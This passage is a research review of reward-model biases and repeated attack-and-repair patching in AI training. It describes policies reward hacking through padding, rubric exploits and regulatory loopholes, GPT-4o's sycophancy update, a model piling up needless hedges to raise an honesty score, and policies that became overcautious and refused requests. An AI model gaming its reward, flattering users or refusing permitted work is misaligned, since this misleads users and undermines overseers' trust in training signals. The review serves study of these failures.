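They measured answer length on 50 new UltraFeedback prompts and accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They also asked 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, without answer options. For each, the policy gave an answer and the probability that it was correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answer. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean the probabilities didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the typical gap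 between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For sycophancy, they counted how often the policy replaced a right answer with a wrong one after the user questioned it. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
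| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Right answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

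Training without a penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence almost unchanged. With the penalty at λ = 8, the policies stated higher confidence, gave fewer right answers, and were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the penalty caused these changes. They were all statistically significant, but the changes in MMLU accuracy and sycophancy were not.

At λ = 4, length clearly fell, but the evidence for the other changes was borderline. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions would by itself give a margin of only about three percentage points either way, so the four policies must have differed considerably.

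Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points at λ = 0 and by 43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the additional 19 points, and higher confidence accounted for the other 4.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy saved tokens by dropping expressions of doubt. They cite evidence that language models write longer, more qualified answers when uncertain. Fein and colleagues' audit showed that the reward model also penalises hedges. Dropping a ten-token hedge would save another 0.8 points at λ = 8. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Lamparth and colleagues propose checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to the trained policies' more confident answers when length is held fixed.

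The penalty may also have been much larger than the bias it was meant to correct. Without the penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit during training may have prevented further growth. At λ = 8, answers ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training. Fein and colleagues had also found that this reward model penalises padding in mathematics. If it added one point per 100 tokens on ordinary prompts, subtracting eight would leave a reliance of −7. That would not count as a correction under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, which requires the reliance to become smaller in absolute value. The experiment is therefore better evidence about strong length penalties than about removing a carefully measured bias.

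### Could shorter answers alone explain the loss?

A length penalty can reduce accuracy even when no reward model scores confident answers higher. Reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, often train on a reward for correctness alone. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to this reward often makes performance worse. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compared three penalty sizes. Larger penalties shortened answers faster, but they also reduced training accuracy faster and lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

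One cause may be that a length penalty on every answer also rewards short wrong ones. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward for all answers with one for correct answers only. Rewarding only correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues applied their penalty to every answer, so it could have had the same problem.

But shortening answers does not always reduce accuracy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning often shortens answers while preserving or improving their correctness. It also found that one small reasoning model's correct answers to a set of mathematics problems averaged 3,518 tokens, and its wrong answers 11,519. This is weak evidence for brevity, because hard problems probably lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes. *Implicit Compression Regularization* compared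 answers within the groups sampled during training and found that shorter ones were initially more likely to be correct, but this advantage faded as training with the penalty continued.

A policy may therefore be able to shorten its answers safely up to a point, after which further cuts do harm. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a sharp collapse in accuracy once answers become shorter than the model needs. Lamparth and colleagues' averages have a similar shape. Between λ = 0 and λ = 4, answers lost 16 tokens and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 4 points. Between λ = 4 and λ = 8, they lost another 18 tokens and accuracy fell by 11 points. But the intervals are wide enough that a steady decline would also fit.

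The comparison with reasoning models has limits, because they may need thousands of tokens to solve a problem, whereas a TriviaQA answer is usually a name or a date. If the policy had always given just a guess and a probability, the penalty had little text to remove. Lamparth and colleagues measured length on UltraFeedback prompts, so their figures do not show whether the TriviaQA answers became shorter. The stable MMLU results don't settle the question either, because those answers are single letters and cannot get shorter.

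The policies might also have declined to answer more often, which would count as an error. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure this but argue that it is unlikely, partly because the judge compared answers with the known correct ones. However, such a judge would also mark a refusal wrong. The rise in stated confidence is better evidence against this explanation, since a policy that declined more often would probably report lower probabilities.

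Another training run could separate these explanations. Fein and colleagues' projection removes most of this reward model's penalty on doubt, so a researcher could apply it and then train with the same length penalty. If TriviaQA accuracy fell just as far, the preference for confidence probably would not be the cause. A check that needs no training would be to instruct the original policy to write equally short answers and measure its accuracy.

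The result counts as harmful substitution whatever the cause, because the classification depends only on what changed. The repair, however, depends on the cause. If the reward for confidence caused the harm, the developer should correct that reward too. If the pressure to be brief caused it, the developer should weaken the length penalty.

### How far the result generalises

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and that all the TriviaQA measures depend on the same judge. They also treat accuracy on TriviaQA as the true reward, although the policies trained on open-ended requests. Users might have preferred the shorter answers to those requests, but the experiment did not measure this.

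There is some similar evidence from other models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that applied a similar length penalty to three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, still fell late in training. The remaining fault was that the policies were too cautious and refused requests they should have answered. Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples and did not compare it with training without the penalty. Excessive caution is almost the opposite of overconfidence, so if the penalty did cause it, a developer can't assume that confidence is the only feature worth watching.

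Skywork-Llama-8B has other biases that a policy could exploit without writing longer answers. Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 suspected biases in it by rewriting answers without changing their length. The reward model favoured ten properties that a stronger language model judged undesirable, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and fabricated quotations from officials. It is unknown whether the policies in the length experiment exploited any of these biases.

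### Length and sycophancy

A length patch could also affect sycophancy if agreeing and disagreeing answers tend to differ in length. Lamparth and colleagues checked for this difference in existing answers to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to be at fault, so an answer that endorsed the writer's behaviour counted as sycophantic. A language-model judge had labelled 39% of the 14,375 answers, which came from eight language models, as endorsements.

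Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for differences between models and posts. Six of the eight models showed the pattern. One likely reason is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation. The researchers who collected the answers had also found that sycophantic ones mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

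The difference is roughly 25 to 30 tokens, which would be worth about two points at λ = 8. A strong length penalty could therefore encourage a policy to side with the user. But this is a correlation between answers, and shortening an answer doesn't necessarily make it more sycophantic, since the policy could cut a greeting or a repeated point.

Lamparth and colleagues had to infer from the data which of the judge's two codes meant endorsement. A mistake would reverse the result, but a separate measure supports their reading. The collection also contained each model's verdict on whether the author was at fault. These verdicts agreed with the endorsement labels in 72% of cases, and would have agreed in only 28% if the codes were reversed. The verdicts had no reliable association with length, perhaps because they came from a different query than the answers whose length was measured.

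Two biases can also increase together. Lamparth and colleagues report that Beigi and colleagues found sycophancy and excessive length to be closely related inside a reward model. When a policy learned to exploit either bias, the other increased too. If we replace confidence with sycophancy in the formula for the normally distributed case, ρ would be negative for the Reddit answers and positive for Beigi and colleagues' policies. Removing a reward for length would then increase sycophancy in the first case and reduce it in the second.

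The length-penalty experiment does not show which effect is more likely. Its sycophancy measure showed no clear change, but the intervals extend about six points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The measure also tested whether a policy abandoned a correct factual answer under pressure, which is a different behaviour from telling people that they acted well.

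## What repeated rounds of attack and repair show

If a patch strengthens another bias, the developer can look for that bias, patch it too and test the reward again. Adversarial retraining works this way. Adv-RM stopped after two rounds, when its own search found nothing more. Whether repeated rounds eventually produce a sound reward depends largely on how much each repair covers and whether later repairs undo it.

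### How long it takes to find every flaw

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyse repeated testing and repair mathematically. Their subject is attacks on deployed AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, but the same reasoning applies to blind spots in a reward model. In their simplest example, a system starts with N flaws, each attempt hits one of the N at random, and the developer repairs whatever it hits. When k flaws remain, an attempt finds one of them with probability k/N, so the expected wait for the next find is N/k attempts. The total is

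N/N + N/(N − 1) + … + N/1 = N · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

For N = 100, this comes to about 519 attempts. The first 50 flaws take 69 of them, the next 40 take 157, and the last ten take 293. The final flaw takes 100 attempts on average. Fifty clean tests in a row are therefore weak evidence that no flaws remain, because they happen 61% of the time when one flaw is left.

This goes much faster when each repair covers a whole family of flaws. An example is teaching a reward model to ignore padding on every subject, rather than only correcting its score for padded answers about bread. If the 100 flaws fall into ten families of ten, and finding one flaw is enough to repair its family, the expected total drops to about 29 attempts. This assumes that all the families are equally easy to find. If one family turns up in only one attempt in a thousand, finding it takes 1,000 attempts on average, however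 broad the repair.

The calculation also assumes that every repair works and that no later change undoes it. Majumdar and Chavan show that the process can tolerate failed repairs. If each repair has an even chance of working, the expected total doubles. Undone repairs are more serious. If every second repair reopened an old flaw, the work would again take about twice as long, but if every repair did so, the number of flaws would never fall. This would happen in a reward model where each patch led to bias substitution.

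Majumdar and Chavan also consider a set of possible attacks that keeps growing, for instance because the system accepts longer and longer conversations. If testing keeps a fixed chance of finding each flaw, it will eventually find any particular one, but there may always be others left, just as someone working through an endless list reaches every item without finishing the list. A growing set of attacks seems closer to the situation of a reward model, since a policy can combine features of its answers in any number of ways.

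Testing that tapers off may miss some flaws even if it continues forever. If the chance of finding a given flaw in round t is 1/t, testing is certain to find it eventually. If the chance is 1/t² from the second round onwards, the flaw has a 50% chance of never being found.

The rest of their paper is about how much a defender should spend to make a human attacker give up. The cost of searching won't stop a policy in training, because the developer pays it. The nearest equivalent for a policy is the KL penalty, which makes exploiting a flaw less rewarding if the policy has to change a lot to reach it.

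### Rubrics that stay beatable

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built attack and repair into a training run. A language model writes medical tasks, each with a rubric that awards points for required content and deducts them for particular errors. The policy trains on the rubric scores. No physician checks these rubrics, and the paper classifies nearly 99% of the generated tasks as hackable.

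To test a rubric, a language model acts as an adversary that reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The honest answer must outscore the adversary's by at least 0.20, on a scale where 1 means all the available points. If it doesn't, the model rewrites both the task and the rubric, and the adversary attacks again. The rewrite replaces the original only if the new exploit does worse against the honest answer than the old one did. After at most two rounds, the task enters training, even if the adversary still wins.

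Repairs continue during training when one of the policy's answers gets the top score but loses to a lower-scoring answer in a comparison that ignores the rubric. A language model proposes new criteria, and a judge checks each one against both answers. A criterion that awards points is kept only if the better answer alone meets it, and one that deducts points is kept only if the top-scoring answer alone meets it.

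One task asked for a teaching summary on collarbone injuries in adolescents. The exploit scored 1.00 and the better answer 0.47 on a 19-point rubric. That rubric rewarded any mention of the danger of missing a displaced bone, so the repair added a 6-point criterion that required a specific consequence. Ignoring any adjustment for length, this lowers the exploit's score to 19/25, or 0.76, and raises the better answer's to about 0.60. The exploit still scores higher, though by a much smaller margin, so the rubric needs another round.

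That was typical of the training run with a 9-billion-parameter policy. After the first patch, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. The system repaired 2,796 tasks before training on them, which cut the exploit's average lead over the honest answer from 0.43 to just 0.01. Before the repair, the honest answer came out ahead in only 0.1% of these tasks. Afterwards it was ahead in 33%, but it reached the required margin of 0.20 in only 22%.

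The acceptance rule guarantees part of this improvement. Exploits and judges' verdicts vary from one attempt to the next, so a system that keeps only the rewrites that reduce the exploit's measured lead would report some progress even if the rubrics were no better. Attacking the accepted rubrics once more, with no selection afterwards, would show how much of the gain was real. The rule also assumes that the honest answer is better than the exploit. If the honest answer recommends the wrong dose of a drug and the exploit does not, the rule would accept a criterion that rewards the wrong dose.

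Results on independent tasks are better evidence that the repairs helped. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks for which physicians wrote both the requests and the rubrics. The untrained policy scored 0.329. Training on tasks and rubrics written by a model with fixed instructions raised the score to 0.424. Changing the instructions in response to the training results raised it to 0.506, and adding the adversary raised it to 0.533. The adversary contributed 2.7 of the 10.9 points gained over fixed instructions.

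This comparison appears to rest on one training run for each system, so chance may account for some of the 2.7 points. Dai and colleagues also take it as support for repairing rubrics repeatedly rather than once. But it compares the full system with one that has no adversary, so it can't show how much a second round adds to the first.

Still, a policy can improve even if an adversary can beat most of its rubrics. Training compares eight of the policy's answers to the same task. It strongly reinforces an exploit that scores 0.43 above an honest answer, but barely reinforces one that scores 0.01 above it. Under moderate optimisation, reducing the reward for a flaw may therefore achieve much of what removing it would.

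The kinds of exploit that remained may help explain why re-attacks succeeded so often. Across runs in medicine, law, finance and science, a language model sorted 12,147 exploits by the rubric fault behind them. In a third of the cases, the answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. One business report treated an entire market as the firm's revenue, yet scored 0.68, while a better report scored 0.32. Loosely worded criteria caused another 29% of the exploits, and faulty answer keys caused 14%. Missing requirements caused at most 1%.

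In the 9-billion-parameter run, 81% of the criteria the system added were new requirements. These help with loose wording, the most common fault in the medical runs, but an answer can meet a new requirement and still contain the false statement that should have lowered its score.

Dai and colleagues also tried to repair whole families of flaws. Another language model turned the exploits into a memo of instructions for writing future rubrics, such as avoiding criteria that only ask whether an answer "mentions" or "discusses" a topic. This repair process was also open to reward hacking, because the model writing the memo was scored on reducing the adversary's lead over the honest answer. It could do so by making rubrics easier, which raised the honest answer's score. Dai and colleagues added a penalty for making rubrics easier, and the system discarded several versions of the memo for this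 reason.

### The worst remaining flaw

Counting flaws can give a false sense of progress, because a policy looks for the most profitable one. In the example with 100 flaws, 50 remain after about 69 attempts, and the worst is as likely as any other to be among them. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, turn this point into a proof. They divide all possible attacks into groups and measure each group by the largest undeserved gain in score that any attack in it achieves. If a repair covers a share ρ of the groups and brings their largest gains down to ε or less, the average over all groups is at most

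ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · (U + ζ)

Here U is the largest gain in any unrepaired group before the repair, and ζ is the largest increase that the repair causes in those groups. A larger ρ lowers this limit on the average when ε is below U + ζ, but the worst case can stay at U + ζ until the developer has repaired the last group.

In a simulation with 576 groups, Shihab and Afrin repaired groups in the order a search reached them. Between 55% and 82% coverage, the worst remaining gain did not change. At 96% coverage it was still 62% of the original maximum, and with one group left it was 15%. The simulation set ζ to zero, so repairs never made another group worse, which retraining a neural network does not guarantee.

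A worst-case guarantee would also require knowing how far every possible attack lies from the nearest one tested and how much the gain can change over that distance. Shihab and Afrin calculate illustrative values for a real reward model but do not present them as guarantees, because their groups cover only a few kinds of edit, not everything a policy could write.

In their experiments with real models, they attacked Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution between 0 and 1. A solution's score was the average of its step scores. They took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and made further edits, such as adding confident "verification" steps. An edit counted as an exploit if it raised the score.

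Adding steps to a solution raises its average score whenever the new steps average higher than the old ones. If a solution has four steps that average 0.7, adding four that average 0.9 raises its score to 0.8. On 107 problems, the search found 44 exploits, and the largest gain was 0.294. Deceptive wording wasn't needed, since in a control experiment filler with no content and restatements of the goal produced 47 exploits, while changing the numbers or steps without padding produced none.

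A simple repair for this whole family is to use the lowest step score instead of the average, because an added step can never raise the lowest score. On GSM8K, this left one exploit. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, it reduced the number of exploits only from 41 to 19, but the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020. Some edits still worked because they changed existing steps instead of only adding new ones.

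Shihab and Afrin also fine-tuned the reward model to give lower scores to the exploits they had found. A new search then found one exploit on GSM8K, down from 44, and none on MATH-500, down from 41. The results were less encouraging in a stricter test on GSM8K, where they repaired the model using exploits from 53 problems and ran the same kind of search on 54 other problems before and after the repair. They also changed the training loss to keep the scores of clean solutions close to their old values. The table gives the range over three repair runs. AUROC here compares correct with corrupted solutions, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between a solution's score and its correctness (1 or 0), so lower is better.

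| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit, out of 54 | 8 | 2–4 |
| Largest gain from an exploit | 0.333 | 0.177–0.212 |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.915–0.935 |
| Brier score | 0.342 | 0.365–0.385 |

Exploits became rarer, but the worst one still gained more than half as much as before, so the count of zero on MATH-500 doesn't mean that this kind of repair removes the weakness. The added restraint on clean scores may explain why more exploits remained in the stricter test than after the earlier repair, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

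The repaired model ranked solutions better, but its calibration worsened because it gave higher scores to both correct and corrupted solutions. If the scores of all answers to a problem rise equally, training that only compares those answers is unaffected, but the rise matters to a developer who accepts every solution above a fixed score.

The choice of attacks for fine-tuning made little difference. Random attacks, or only the strongest ones, worked at least as well as a collection chosen for variety, while fine-tuning on clean solutions alone changed nothing. In the stricter test, every exploit in the repair set was a form of verification padding, so the experiment can't show whether the repair protects against other exploits. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that a policy trained to attack the model might find failures that their fixed types of edit would miss.

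### Exploits that adapt to the patch

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used the policy as the attacker. Their rewards come from simulated rules, not from a reward model trained on preferences, so the results apply to learned reward models only by analogy. Each of their 72 environments describes a set of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions, and a way of scoring outcomes. The policy writes a plan in ordinary prose, and a second language model identifies the actions in the plan and works out their score. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a written patch to the rules, and later plans that violate the patch earn nothing.

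Liu and colleagues built 32 environments by removing amendments that had closed known loopholes from real regulations. Nobody asked the policy to look for loopholes, but after ten rounds of training its plans matched 61% of the missing amendments. A model with fixed weights that also saw a growing list of patches matched only 43%. An audit that uses a fixed attacker may therefore miss loopholes that training would find.

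In the environment based on American drug patents, the policy kept finding ways to prolong a monopoly despite several patches. The first patch allowed a drug company only one 30-month delay of each generic competitor, as a 2003 law does. The next patches limited settlements that pay competitors to stay out of the market, and later ones restricted repeated lawsuits and minor reformulations of the same drug. The policy may have known some of this history from its original training, so the order in which it found these tactics is weaker evidence of independent search than it looks.

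Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments. Scores peaked early in most of them, but the number of loopholes kept growing until the last round. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later plans kept the same underlying exploit while adapting to the wording of the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism in place.

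The count kept growing, but the later plans often scored low, so patching may still have helped. The training method also encouraged continued search by giving a bonus to any valid plan that beat the best score so far. A policy trained without that bonus might have settled on one high-scoring loophole or stopped finding new ones.

General protections did little to stop the policy from finding loopholes. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many of the historical loopholes the policy eventually found. A KL penalty also made only a marginal difference in three high-stakes environments. Making the policy's plans less varied worked best, lowering the share of amendments matched from 70% to 57%.

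Unlike these policies, a policy that trains against a patched reward model cannot read the patch, but it can still learn from the scores which versions of a behaviour avoid the penalty. For example, if a patch lowers the score for "I'm confident that" but not for "There is no doubt that", the policy can easily switch to the second phrase.

### What developers have reported

OpenAI is one of two developers that have described similar problems in training widely used models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and that the company began to withdraw the update three days later.

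The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation, in which the company calls this signal often useful but says that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". This can reverse a policy's incentives. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by one point under the old signal and raises it by two under the new one. If the old signal's weight falls from 100% to 60% and the new one gets the other 40%, flattery goes from losing one point to gaining 0.2, though neither signal has changed. The new signal may still improve many other answers.

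According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the sycophancy, and its instructions to testers did not mention it. Some testers noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because trials with users had produced favourable results. Those trials were unlikely to catch the problem, since they also relied on users' approval.

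Withdrawing the update restored the earlier model, removing the new fault and whatever the update had improved. For a lasting repair, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced changes to training and to the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy, and more safeguards for honesty. These plans are broader than patching one reward, but the post gives no evidence of how well they worked.

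Anthropic trained its model Mythos Preview with a reward meant to encourage honesty. The Spanish technology site Xataka (2026), citing Anthropic's account, reports that during reinforcement learning in February 2026 the model learned to pile up warnings and qualifications because they raised its score. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment, meaning the tasks and the rules for rewarding them, before continuing.

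A qualification is honest when the model has a reason for doubt, but an honesty reward that responds to the qualification itself also rewards unjustified doubt. An attempt to correct the penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues found in five reward models could cause the same problem. Xataka does not say whether Anthropic introduced its honesty reward for that purpose, so the case is not necessarily a failed patch.

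Returning to a version of the policy that had not yet learned an exploit also avoids having to train the exploit out, though it loses a few days' training. By the time a developer notices an exploit, the policy has already learned it, so correcting the reward still leaves further training to remove it.

The larger difficulty was the number of environments. According to Xataka, Anthropic was creating them faster than its automated tools and human reviewers could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Reviewers had also dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms, which violates the coverage model's assumption that every problem found is repaired.

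New environments also bring new flaws. If a developer adds 100 environments a week and 10% are faulty, it has to repair ten a week to keep the total from growing, and the easy faults will run out. Freezing changes for a month at least kept the set of possible faults from growing during that time.

Anthropic has since written that it is again working to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also repeats a warning from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. If so, a reward that survived every attack by one model may fail when the next, more capable model trains on it.
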